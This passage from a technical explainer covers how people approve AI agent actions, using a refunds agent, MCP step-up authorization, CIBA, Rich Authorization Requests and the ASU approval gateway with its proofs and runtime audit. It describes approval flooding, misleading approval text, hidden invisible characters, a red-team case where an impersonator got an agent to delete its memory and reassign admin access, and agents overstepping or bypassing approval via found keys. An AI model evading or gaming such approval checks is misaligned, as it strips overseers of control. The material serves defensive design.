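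An attacker can also create fatigue by making an agent send requests repeatedly until someone approves one. Kodathala and colleagues tested this flooding on a simulated approver that checked the main details of each request and overlooked differences at assumed rates. Without limits on requests, the attack succeeded in every trial. ASU allows one open request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, limits each session to six calls a minute, and locks the agent out after three refusals. With those limits, flooding still succeeded in 45 to 60 percent of trials.

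No people took part, so those percentages depend on the assumed rates. Whatever the rates, the limits only partly work because each request that gets through gives the approver another chance to make a mistake. Limits are still worth having, but developers can't assume their software includes them, since none of the seven agent toolkits on which the team could measure flooding had any.

### Fewer requests or more?

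Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that asking users for approval less often can improve security. At OpenAI, where they work, users frustrated by frequent approval requests switched the company's coding agent to a mode with no enforced restrictions, or wrote rules so broad that they allowed almost any program. A system that asks too often can therefore end up with less oversight than one that asks occasionally.

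A simulation by Kodathala and colleagues gives this argument some support. They assumed that each request makes an approver more likely to accept the next one, then compared policies. Attacks succeeded in 62 percent of sessions when nothing needed approval, 35 percent when everything did, and 31 percent when only amounts and new payees did. The last two rates are close, and which is lower depends on the assumptions about approver fatigue. Most of the successful attacks under the selective policy came from actions that didn't need approval.

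Yan's experiment supports asking more often. Each of the 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to decide on every action blocked about 60 percent of the excessive ones. People who had written rules in advance blocked about 40 percent, although they saw only 11 requests on average instead of 18. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions during the task, and they approved more of what they saw. This may be because writing rules made them feel that part of the checking was already done, but the experiment can't confirm that. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison a little.

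These results conflict less than they seem to. Yan's participants answered at most 18 requests in a session of a few minutes, while the sharp drop in Anthropic's study came after 50. Fatigue is a strong reason to cut requests from a coding agent that interrupts all day, but a weak one for the refunds manager, who would get 15 requests a day even at the lower threshold. For her, the main drawback is the time they take. The shop could reasonably start with a $20 threshold and raise it to $50 once she has seen how the agent handles small refunds.

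The size of the decision in each request also matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3 percent of requests for single actions but 39 percent of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that people do engage when a decision is large enough to be meaningful to them. The manager may be better at judging one request to "refund 400 dollars for this order" than ten separate requests to pay 40.

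### Choosing the approver

| Approver | Conflict of interest | Likely error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requesting user, such as Ruth | Wants the case finished | Approves something helpful that she has no authority to allow |
| Resource owner, here the refunds manager | May want to keep refund costs down | Misjudges a case she hasn't followed |
| Two people | Each can leave the work to the other | Both believe the same misleading summary |
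| Language model | Its vendor may profit from fewer interruptions | Treats a vague remark as consent |

The user who requested a task knows it best and is usually available, but people tend to approve extra actions that look useful. When Yan's assistant offered to make an unrequested call to the airport, 30 of the 34 people deciding on every action agreed. Only seven of them let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

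The user may also lack the authority to approve an action, just as Ruth cannot approve large refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security updates and has broad access to company devices. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. Asking that employee to confirm the deletion would not help, because they lack the authority to approve it.

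The resource owner, in this case the refunds manager, has the authority to approve a refund. She answers for the budget and knows the policy, but she hasn't read the customer's messages and depends on the information in the request. If her bonus depends on low refund costs, she may also refuse customers who deserve their money. The shop should review her refusals as well as her approvals.

Requiring two approvers makes it harder for a dishonest employee to authorize a payment alone, but it helps less against inattention. If each approver caught 13.6 percent of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would catch about 25 percent. In practice their mistakes will often coincide, because both read the same request and each may trust the other to check it. The system also has to confirm that the two approvers are different people. Kodathala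 and colleagues recount a case from a red-team exercise (a staged attack to find weaknesses) in which an agent double-checked before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the same person, who didn't own the system.

In Anthropic's experiment, a language model reviewing commands blocked 89 percent of the dangerous ones, and the rate stayed the same however long the session ran. A reviewing model also removes most interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 720 would have required a person's approval. Their reviewing model approved 713 of these and refused seven, and three of the refusals ended with a question to the user.

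The reviewer should be separate from the working agent, because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat approval as an obstacle. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from its reviewer so that the agent can't talk it into approving an action. Even so, the reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When it did, it had usually recognised the danger but misread what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. At the shop, a similar reviewer might wrongly decide that Ruth's "please sort this out" covers a 400-dollar refund.

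OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead its reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues say it guarantees nothing. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Microsoft's design for agent approvals goes further and doesn't accept a model's output as a substitute where human approval is required.

For the refunds agent, the best arrangement is to let a model refuse suspicious requests but not approve any in the manager's place. Ruth can confirm the facts of a case she has handled, and the manager decides on refunds above the threshold. Two people should approve any change to the agent's limits, because one bad change would affect every later refund. They should make it in the gateway's settings, which the agent cannot access.

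## How an agent requests more authority during a task

A 400-dollar refund needs the refunds manager's approval, so a request has to reach her, and the gateway then needs proof that she approved it. The agent's software has to find out which permission it lacks, get a token that includes that permission, and retry the refund. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines an exchange for this called the Step-Up Authorization Flow. The steps below follow the July 2026 version of MCP's *Authorization* specification.

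Authorization is optional in MCP, and the flow applies only to HTTP connections. A tool that runs on the agent's own machine gets its credentials from its environment instead, so it needs a different check.

### The messages behind a 400-dollar refund

Suppose the shop's gateway is an MCP server. The refunds manager is at her desk and has given the agent a case about a broken sofa to handle on her behalf. The agent's access token has four scopes: `messages:read`, `orders:read`, `replies:send` and `refunds:create`. The shop has also defined `refunds:large`, which the gateway requires for any refund above 50 dollars. The names and addresses are illustrative.

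The agent's software first calls the refund tool. The body of the message, left out here, contains the order number and the amount.

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer ORDINARY_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
Content-Type: application/json
```

The gateway finds that the token is genuine but doesn't include `refunds:large`, so it refuses:

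```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="refunds:large",
                         error_description="Refunds above 50 dollars need approval"
```

A 403 status means the token is valid but doesn't permit this action, whereas a missing or expired token produces a 401. The `WWW-Authenticate` header, called a challenge, lists the missing scope. A full challenge also gives the address of a document that identifies the authorization server. MCP lets a server determine the required scopes from the details of the call, so the same tool can require one scope for 40 dollars and another for 400. If an action needs two extra scopes, the server should list both in one challenge so that the manager only has to answer once.

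The agent's software now opens the manager's browser at the authorization server, with a new authorization request. It is shown here with line breaks and simplified encoding:

```http
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=refunds-agent
    &scope=messages:read+orders:read+replies:send+refunds:create+refunds:large
    &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fgateway.shop.example%2Fmcp
    &code_challenge=ONE_TIME_CHALLENGE
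    &code_challenge_method=S256 HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.shop.example
```

The `resource` field names the gateway as the only place the new token should work. The `code_challenge` field stops anyone who intercepts the authorization server's reply from using it. The request also repeats the four scopes the agent already has.

If the manager approves, the authorization server sends her browser back to the agent's software with a one-time code, which the software exchanges for a new token:

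```http
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: application/json
Cache-Control: no-store

{
  "access_token": "ELEVATED_TOKEN",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 600,
  "scope": "messages:read orders:read replies:send refunds:create refunds:large"
}
```

Finally, the software repeats the original call with one header changed:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: gateway.shop.example
Authorization: Bearer ELEVATED_TOKEN
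MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: create_refund
Content-Type: application/json
```

The gateway finds `refunds:large` in the token and pays the customer. It doesn't need a record of the first attempt. Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* explains that each request in this version of MCP carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can handle it.

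If the gateway refuses again, the client should retry no more than a few times, counting attempts for each operation, and then treat the failure as permanent. Without this limit, one misconfigured scope could send the manager an endless series of approval pages.

The language model has no part in this process after it chooses the refund. The surrounding software holds both tokens. Kasselman and colleagues would bar the model from seeing any credentials, because a misleading message could cause it to reveal them.

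Two weaknesses remain. The manager has approved a scope, so the token would also permit other large refunds for ten minutes unless the shop ties her approval to this refund. The second weakness is that the approval page opens for whoever is using the agent. If Ruth had assigned the case, she would see the page, and the authorization server would have to refuse her because she has no authority over large refunds. MCP doesn't define a way to forward the request to the manager.

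The shop should also check how the agent gets its first token. The exchange begins with a 401 response, which should list the scopes to request. If it lists none, the client requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, the server's published list. An agent could therefore start work with `refunds:large` just because someone added it to that list for completeness.

### Why the client asks for its old scopes again

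Under MCP's rule, a client requests its earlier scopes along with the ones in the challenge, because the challenge lists only the scopes needed for the current action. RFC 6750, the standard for using access tokens over HTTP, defines the `scope` field this way. A client that requested only the scopes in the challenge would receive a token without the others.

In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes testing an official MCP example client against a server from WunderGraph, his employer. The client began with permission to read employee records and then called a tool that changes them. The server required the write scope, and the client requested only that scope, so it lost the read scope. The next read failed, so the client requested the read scope and lost the write scope. The browser opened new approval pages in an endless loop.

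At the time, MCP advised servers to include a client's existing scopes in each challenge. Soormally objected that this made every server track what each client already had, and that the challenge no longer described what the action required. He proposed that clients combine the scopes instead, and the July version adopted that approach. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) connects the change with long-running work, in which an agent may need more privileges as new information arrives.

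The rule prevents the loop, but authority builds up. Suppose the refunds agent needs three elevations in one session:

| Action | Scope in the challenge | Scopes in the new token | Scopes beyond the original four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine work | None | 4 | 0 |
| Refund 400 dollars | `refunds:large` | 5 | 1 |
| See which card paid for an order | `cards:read` | 6 | 2 |
| Open an order from two years ago | `orders:archive` | 7 | 3 |

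The last action needs only `orders:archive`, but the token also permits large refunds and access to card details, so three eligible permissions have become standing ones during the session. If a customer's message then misleads the agent into making another large refund, the gateway issues no challenge because the token already has the scope.

A refusal may not remove a scope from later requests either. The flow's instructions refer to the scopes a client has previously *requested*, which can include one the manager refused. `cards:read` could appear again on her next approval page, among six other scopes, and she could approve it without noticing.

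### Keeping the extra authority separate

The agent's software can avoid the build-up by keeping its old token for routine work, alongside the new one, and choosing the right token for each request. Lombardo, Babeanu and colleagues (2025) propose a more general kind of challenge in *OAuth 2.0 step-up authorization challenge proto*. They leave the choice to each application, but note that keeping both tokens can work better when the new one is short-lived and suits a single call. The refunds agent would use its ordinary token for messages, orders and small refunds. For the sofa, it would obtain a second token with only `refunds:large`, use it once and discard it. After three such elevations, it would be back to four scopes instead of seven.

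This departs from MCP's flow, which the shop is free to do because the union rule is only a recommendation. But an ordinary client may treat each new token as a replacement for the last one. If the authorization server sent it a token with only `refunds:large`, the client would lose its other scopes and could enter the loop that Soormally found, so the shop has to change the client and the authorization server together.

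*OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows* (Jia and Peng, 2026) favors requesting authority once, at the start of a task. The agent plans its steps, combines the scopes they need and requests them together, which reduces interruptions and keeps tasks from stopping halfway. This requires each tool to publish the scopes it needs, but MCP has no standard way to do that.

They acknowledge two drawbacks. The agent keeps each step's permissions after completing that step, and a person facing a long list of scopes may approve it without understanding it. Their remedies include exchanging the token for a narrower one after each step and revoking everything when the task ends. The exchange doesn't cancel the broader token, so the client must also discard or revoke it. Any refresh token from the same approval needs similar treatment, since it could be used to regain the extra scopes.

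Asking once works well for a fixed sequence of steps, such as a monthly report that reads three systems and writes to a fourth. It works poorly for the refunds agent, which would hold `refunds:large` while reading the customer messages most likely to mislead it.

### When the person has left

A token can still have every scope an action requires hours after the person who approved it has left. *MCP* (2026), an article by the sign-in software vendor WorkOS, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the call succeeds whether or not anyone is still at the keyboard.

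Step-up authorization can't help here, because no permission is missing. The server needs step-up authentication, which requires a person to prove their identity again, more recently or more strongly. The IETF standard for this is RFC 9470. Suppose the manager signed in at 9:00 and the agent attempts the refund at 14:00, which is 18,000 seconds later. A gateway that requires a sign-in within the last five minutes could respond:

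```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_user_authentication",
                         error_description="Sign in again to continue",
                         acr_values="passkey",
                         max_age="300"
```

The `acr_values` field lists the acceptable kinds of sign-in, using labels that the gateway and the authorization server have agreed on. The `max_age` field gives the maximum number of seconds allowed since the last sign-in. The client copies both into a new authorization request, and the manager signs in again. The new token records the time of that sign-in in `auth_time` and its kind in `acr`, so the gateway can check both. If the client used a refresh token instead, the gateway would reject the resulting token because its `auth_time` would still be 9:00.

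MCP doesn't support this exchange. WorkOS points out that the July 2026 version omits RFC 9470 from its list of standards and uses none of the terms above. The draft specification on the Model Context Protocol website, as of 31 October 2026, has the same step-up flow and doesn't use those terms either. A server could send the challenge anyway, but MCP gives clients no instructions for handling it.

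The similar names can lead developers to build a client that responds to an old sign-in by requesting more scopes. This is a serious mistake because the client gains authority just when the server has detected that nobody may be watching.

MCP does support this kind of check through a feature called URL mode elicitation. A server can pause a tool call and send the user to a web page, where the shop can require a new sign-in before showing the refund. The server must confirm that the person who opens the page is the user it meant to ask. Otherwise, someone could forward the link and collect another person's approval. WorkOS, which sells software for this approach, recommends it but notes that MCP forbids servers from using the feature in place of MCP's normal authorization. WorkOS interprets this rule as allowing an extra confirmation from a user who already has access, but acknowledges that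 the specification doesn't say exactly which uses are allowed.

Ruth could sign in ten seconds before the 400-dollar refund and still have no authority to approve it, so the gateway has to check the permission and the sign-in separately.

### Reaching someone on another device

The refunds agent usually works through the inbox alone, with no browser to open. Under MCP, a client acting on its own behalf may respond to a scope challenge by attempting the step-up flow or aborting the request immediately.

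Kasselman and colleagues suggest Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation. "Backchannel" means that the agent's software contacts the authorization server directly instead of going through a browser. For the sofa, the exchange would go like this:

1. The agent's software authenticates to the authorization server, requests `refunds:large`, and identifies the refunds manager as the person to ask.
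2. The authorization server returns a reference number for the request and sends a notification to the manager's phone.
3. The manager signs in on her phone and approves or refuses.
4. Meanwhile, the agent's software checks back every few seconds, using the reference number. After an approval, it receives an access token.
5. It retries the refund with that token.

The manager can approve the refund from anywhere, and the agent never handles her password. The token represents her authority, so the agent is acting on her behalf for this refund even though it started the case on its own. The log should name both the agent and the manager.

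If the approver is asleep, the request expires. The agent should then leave the case open and move on to the next one, and its software shouldn't resend the request every few minutes all night.

CIBA lets the client include a short message for the approver, such as "Refund 400 dollars for order A1042". The message helps, but it comes from the agent's side. If the model writes it and has been misled, the message can mislead the manager too, so the shop should fill in its text from the order records.

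Kasselman and colleagues also warn that CIBA is awkward to use in the middle of a task, because it defines how a client starts a request but not how a server's refusal should lead to one. They expect more design work may be needed, and the shop would have to build that connection itself. They say more firmly that clicking "allow" in an agent's own interface isn't authorization unless the authorization server issues a grant that reflects it, because the service receiving the call can't otherwise verify the click.

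### Describing the refund instead of naming a scope

None of these exchanges changes the fact that `refunds:large` covers 400 dollars and 4,000 alike. Rich Authorization Requests, defined in RFC 9396, let a client describe the access it wants in a structured form. For the sofa, the request could include:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "order": "A1042",
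  "amount": {"currency": "USD", "value": "400.00"}
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to the manager and attach them to the token. The gateway compares the call with the details and rejects a refund of 4,000 dollars or a refund for a different order. Client software can send the same details in a browser request or through CIBA.

RFC 9396 leaves open how the client learns which fields the service expects. Usually it learns them from documentation written for developers. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes that the service supply the details itself. The gateway would refuse the refund with the error code `insufficient_authorization` and include a completed description, built from the failed call. The client would copy that description into its authorization request without having to understand it. In one of Zehavi's examples, the description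 specifies a payment of 100 euros and the account to receive it.

The proposal also lets a challenge include a reference code for the missing authorization. If the client gets a new token and the service returns the same code, the client must stop and report the failure. The code also lets a client reuse a token it already has for the same kind of action. A service that requires single-use tokens leaves the code out, as the shop should for large refunds.

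*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure to carry a rule instead of a single action. In its example, an agent may add items to a shopping cart if the amount is at most 50, and the service applies the rule to every call. The shop could put its 50-dollar limit in the token this way. But the agent's side submits the rule in this design, so the authorization server has to check it against the shop's own policy. Otherwise, the agent could submit a rule with a higher limit.

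A service can thus refuse a valid token for several reasons, and each calls for a different response:

| What is missing | Error code | Contents of the challenge | Where it is defined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A scope | `insufficient_scope` | The scopes required | RFC 6750, and used by MCP |
| A recent or strong sign-in | `insufficient_user_authentication` | `acr_values` and `max_age` | RFC 9470, but not used by MCP |
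| Details of the action | `insufficient_authorization` | A completed description of the action | Zehavi's draft |
| Approval of one transaction | `transaction_authorization_required` | A signed description of the transaction | Draft by Rosomakho and colleagues |

The last row comes from *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026). In this design, the service signs its description so that the agent can't alter it. The authorization server decides who must approve, and can choose someone other than the agent's user. Of these proposals, this one fits the shop best, because Ruth could assign the case and the request would go to the manager.

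### Which parts are finished standards

RFC 6750, RFC 9396 and RFC 9470 are published IETF standards, and CIBA is a published OpenID Foundation standard. The newer proposals are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit one as an individual, and it expires after six months unless renewed. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to work on it but has not necessarily approved its contents.

| Draft | Purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
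| --- | --- | --- |
| Lombardo and colleagues | General step-up authorization challenge | Expired on 1 January 2026 |
| Zehavi | Returns the missing authorization details | OAuth working group draft, expires 24 February 2027 |
| Rosomakho and colleagues | Signed challenge for one transaction | Individual draft, expires 27 December 2026 |
| Jia and Peng | One request for all the scopes in a task | Individual draft, expires 15 February 2027 |
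| Liu and colleagues | Rules and proof of consent in tokens | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | General practice for agent authorization | Replaced by a draft of the IETF's WIMSE working group |

In May 2026, Lombardo wrote on the OAuth group's mailing list that the earliest proposal had struggled because it tried to cover every kind of challenge, and the full range was hard to define. Another problem was that it put instructions in the response body, which MCP already uses for its own messages. He pointed to later drafts on the same problem by Zehavi and by Rosomakho and colleagues.

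At least one draft, *OAuth Client Challenge Protocol* (Kahrer, 2026), addresses cases with no user present. It would let an authorization server postpone its decision and ask the agent's software for more proof, such as evidence that its mandate is still current. The draft's first version was set to expire on 20 November 2026.

Many of these proposals will probably disappear. According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), one participant counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could read. The group's chair said that existing working group documents would take priority, and that he wanted people willing to implement any new ones. By that test, Zehavi's draft is the safest to plan around. The shop could already use Rich Authorization Requests without that draft by agreeing on the fields with its own developers.

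### Support in clients and software kits

Support for MCP's flow was patchy before the July release. In February 2026, a user of the coding program Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (gurudatta-stripe, 2026) that version 2.4.21 displayed the scope error but offered no way to approve more access, so the user had to log out and repeat the whole consent process. The person who replied on Cursor's forum was willing to pass the report on but couldn't find an MCP server to test it with, because all the ones they used granted the full permissions of the user's account. If few servers issue challenges, client developers have little reason to build the flow, which in turn discourages server developers from issuing challenges.

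A developer's post on OpenAI's forum, *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, complained that OpenAI's instructions for building apps differed from MCP's on how to request more scopes. WorkOS cites reports that some clients with a valid refresh token never show the user the challenge. These clients may be renewing the token instead, which can't add a scope.

The official software kits for building clients and servers are still gaining support for requesting more authority during a task. On 13 June 2026, koic (2026) merged a change for accumulating scopes into the Ruby kit. For the TypeScript kit, SamMorrowDrums (2026) proposed server support in which developers list the scopes each tool requires. The kit would check them before the tool runs, because once a tool is running, the server has already sent its status code and can't change it to 403.

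If the kit assigns scopes by tool, the refunds agent needs the same scope for a 40-dollar refund as for a 400-dollar one. The shop could offer separate tools for small and large refunds, or add its own check of the amount before the server responds.

WunderGraph's server already supports the whole exchange, although WunderGraph notes that the client must support step-up too. For clients that replace their scopes instead of adding to them, the server has a setting that includes their existing scopes in the challenge, as MCP used to advise.

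These are individual bug reports and code changes, mostly from before July, so they don't show how many current clients handle the flow correctly. The shop can test its own client in an afternoon by requesting a large refund to check that an approval page appears, looking up an order afterwards to see whether the client kept its old scopes, and then refusing a request to see whether the client stops repeating it. If the client fails, the gateway can hold the refund and message the manager directly, which requires no step-up support in the client.

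## Tying an approval to the exact action

A token with the scope `refunds:large` doesn't show which large refund the manager approved. Banks have a similar problem with online payments. A criminal who controls part of the connection can wait for the customer to enter a security code, then change where the money goes.

European payment law uses dynamic linking to tie an authentication code to one particular payment. According to the regulation's introduction (EUR-Lex, 2018), the reason is that remote electronic payments carry a higher risk of fraud. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a payment provider must show the payer the amount and the payee, and may accept the code only for that amount and payee. If either changes, the code stops working. The provider must also protect what appears on the payer's screen, since a correctly linked code doesn't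 help someone who saw the wrong payee. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the specified payees.

### Two requirements for an agent's approval

A bank usually controls the page where its customer approves a payment. With an agent, the software asking for approval may be the software an attacker has taken over. Kodathala and colleagues, who built the experimental gateway ASU, adapt the banking rule into a test with two requirements:

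- A compromised agent cannot produce the approval.
- The approval covers exactly the action that executes.

Meeting the second requirement is called effect binding, which means tying an approval to the exact action and arguments that will execute. Many familiar kinds of approval fail at least one of the two:

| How the manager approves | Can a compromised agent get around it? |
| --- | --- |
| She types "yes" in the agent's chat | Yes, because the agent can write to the same chat |
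| She gives the agent a one-time code | Yes, because the code works for any call |
| She approves "this session" on her phone | Yes, because every later call in the session is covered |
| She taps "approve" on her phone, under text the agent wrote | Yes, because the agent can describe a different refund |
| She approves one stored refund, under text the gateway wrote | Only if she overlooks what the text shows |

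*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, counts 15 production systems that pause an agent for approval. Such approvals have already failed in practice. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories from three deployed agent products, whose flaws have all since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts it was based on had changed.

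Identity checks inside a chat fail in a similar way. Kodathala and colleagues describe a red-team case in which an outsider changed their Discord display name to the owner's. The agent accepted the outsider as the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another case, two agents rightly distrusted an email, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, which could also have been compromised.

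### One 400-dollar refund under ASU

ASU runs on a separate machine from the agent and holds the credentials for the payment service. For the broken sofa, it would work like this:

1. The agent's software sends the gateway a refund call with the order, the amount and the card to refund. It can add an explanation, which the gateway keeps apart from the call.
2. The gateway rewrites the call as a canonical action record, meaning a record with only one permitted way to write it. Without this step, two programs could write the same refund with the fields in a different order and appear to disagree.
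3. The gateway runs the record through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a short fingerprint called a digest.
4. The shop's policy requires approval for this amount, so the gateway stores the record and gives the agent only a reference number.
5. The manager opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway's own code writes the approval card from the stored record.
6. She approves with a passkey, a private key that her phone unlocks with, for example, her fingerprint. The phone signs a value computed from the digest, the reference number and a random number.
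7. The gateway checks the signature against her public key and marks the refund as approved.
8. The agent's software retries with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the refund it stored in step 4.

The record might look like this, with invented details and some fields left out:

```json
{
  "agent": "refunds-agent",
  "arguments": {
    "amount_cents": 40000,
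    "currency": "USD",
    "order": "A1042",
    "payee": "card-7315"
  },
  "effect_class": "pay",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T14:10:00Z",
  "principal": "refunds-manager",
  "session": "case-2208",
  "tool": "create_refund"
}
```

Written as formulas, the two computations are:

```text
digest    = SHA-256(canonical record)
challenge = SHA-256(canonical {version tag, digest, approval id, random number, grant digest})
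```

The grant digest is empty unless the manager also ticks "allow similar", which creates a reusable approval. The challenge is itself a canonical record, so shifting characters from one field to the next always changes its text.

Suppose an attacker takes over the agent after the manager has approved, and the retry names a different card:

| | Payee | Digest (invented and shortened) |
| --- | --- | --- |
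| Approved refund | card-7315 | 4be0…91d7 |
| Retried refund | card-8840 | c27a…063f |

The digests differ, so the gateway returns the error `effect_mismatch` and pays nobody. If the retry contains only the reference number, the gateway pays card-7315, the card in its stored record, so the agent cannot supply a new payee. A second retry with the same number fails because the gateway has already marked the approval as used.

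The digest can't help if the agent names card-8840 from the start. The gateway would then store, display and execute a refund to the wrong card, and the manager would have to notice the error, so the wording and layout of the approval card matter as much as the signature.

### What the approval card has to show

ASU's card lists every recipient in its title and flags any new ones. It puts quotation marks around text values and shows each value's type, so that two different actions never look the same. It shows invisible characters as visible markers, because an agent could otherwise use thousands of blank ones to push a harmful instruction off the screen. The card keeps the agent's explanation collapsed in a box labeled "untrusted".

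The gateway also limits what can reach the card. Each tool declares its fields in advance, and the gateway refuses any call that contains an undeclared field. A call can have only one amount. Otherwise an agent might send 10,000 dollars in one field and minus 10,000 in another, and a check that added them up would get zero.

Kodathala and colleagues found that the Model Context Protocol's form-based approval requests have none of these protections. The software kit passes a server's message to the client unchanged, even if it contains hundreds of invisible characters. In their test, payments of 10 and 10,000 to two different accounts produced identical requests, and both went through once the user accepted. MCP's specification directs sensitive requests to URL mode, so the shop should use URL mode for refunds and generate the web page from the stored record.

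### Seven properties

Kodathala and colleagues break their test into seven properties. For the refunds manager, they amount to this:

| Property | In plain words |
| --- | --- |
| Agent independence | Nothing the agent controls can read, fake, answer, cover up or reuse her approval |
| Effect binding | Only the refund she signed for can execute |
| Freshness and single use | Her approval expires, and works once |
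| Trusted rendering | The gateway writes everything on the card except the agent's labelled explanation |
| Non-repudiation | An outsider with her public key can verify what her phone signed |
| Scope integrity | A reusable approval covers only the variations she agreed to |
| Flood resistance | The agent can't get approval by sending request after request |

The first property depends on where the approval happens. The agent can reach its memory, its tools, the chat, the machine it runs on and any credentials stored there. A passkey on that machine would count as a second factor for a person signing in, but it doesn't make the approval independent of the agent. The shop also has to route every payment through the gateway. If the agent can find a payment administrator's key and call the payment service directly, as in the coat example, it can bypass the manager's approval.

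### What the formal proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exist within a mathematical model of it. The simulated attacker fully controlled the agent and could see every signature and everything the gateway returned. All 53 statements they tested had the expected result. The security properties held, and the deliberately weakened designs failed.

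Single use holds in the model without extra assumptions about the people or devices. The proof that a refund executes only if the manager approved it needs three:

- The manager decides from the gateway's part of the card and ignores the agent's explanation. Otherwise the agent could write "send 5 to Alice" beside a payment of 500 to an attacker.
- Only the manager can register her first passkey. If the agent could register one in her name first, it could approve its own refunds. ASU prevents this with a one-time registration link that reaches her outside the agent's channels.
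- The approval page is honest. A phone signs the challenge without displaying it, so a corrupted page could show the sofa refund while obtaining a signature for a different one.

When the team removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found the corresponding attack. The team also assumed that no attacker can find two records with the same SHA-256 digest.

These assumptions limit what the signature can prove. Suppose the manager later denies approving a refund. An accountant can use her public key to confirm that her phone signed that refund's digest, even if the approval page was corrupt. To conclude that she saw the right amount and payee, the accountant also has to trust the page. A shop that controls its gateway can reasonably trust the page, but it should guard changes to the page as carefully as changes to the refund limits.

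A simpler design could use a secret that the gateway and the phone share. In Tamarin, this design passed every test except non-repudiation, because the gateway could have created the record by itself. That may be enough for a small shop, which would mainly want to stop the agent from changing a refund. A passkey's signature matters more if someone outside the shop might dispute the record.

### The audit of agent runtimes

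Most developers use the approval feature of a runtime, the software kit that runs the agent and passes its calls to tools, rather than building their own approval system. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes for their October 2026 study. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, without running it.

To test binding, they let a run pause for approval and then tried to change the action before it resumed. A runtime failed if anyone able to call its normal "resume" function could change what executed. It passed only if it also withstood someone who could edit its saved data. Edits by the approver didn't count against it. Two runtimes had more than one approval mechanism, and for some mechanisms the test didn't apply, which left eight results:

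| Mechanism | Result | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Passed | It rejected a resumed run with different arguments |
| AutoGen's code approval | Passed | It ran exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Passed | The arguments never left the server |
| Google ADK | Partly passed | It rejected mismatched confirmations, but an edit to its session store could change the action |
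| LangGraph | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Agno | Failed | It ran whatever arguments were in the saved state |
| Pydantic AI | Failed | It ran the arguments in a message history that the caller supplied |
| CrewAI's tool hook | Failed, with low severity | A later piece of code could change arguments that an earlier one had approved |

MCP passed despite the weak approval forms described above because nobody could alter the payment on the server. The user still couldn't tell from the form which payment they were approving.

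Updating Agno doesn't necessarily fix the problem. An earlier report found that someone could substitute a different action in versions 2.5.6 to 3.0.9. The audit reproduced this in 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, the newest release it tested. Version 3.1.3 did stop a simple replay from executing the same call twice.

In five of the mechanisms, an approval worked only once while the run moved forward, but the action executed again if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state and resumed it. For the refunds agent, recovering from a crash could pay a customer a second 400 dollars, even with no attacker involved. The approval needs its own identifier, stored outside the run, so that restoring the run doesn't make the approval valid again.

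None of the ten runtimes creates an approval record that an outsider could verify, according to the team's reading of the programming interfaces. They usually store approvals as unsigned yes-or-no flags. The audit covered each runtime's documented feature. A careful developer could close several of the gaps by adding single-use identifiers and letting only a trusted service resume runs. The audit excluded Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor because they are proprietary, so the results don't show how those products handle approvals.

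### Binding and trusted cards stop different attacks

To measure how much each part of the design contributes, Kodathala and colleagues then built nine versions of the gateway, most of them missing some part, and ran 27,108 scripted trials with an agent under an attacker's control. They counted an attack as successful only if a simulated ledger of payments, emails and files showed the harmful action, regardless of what the agent reported.

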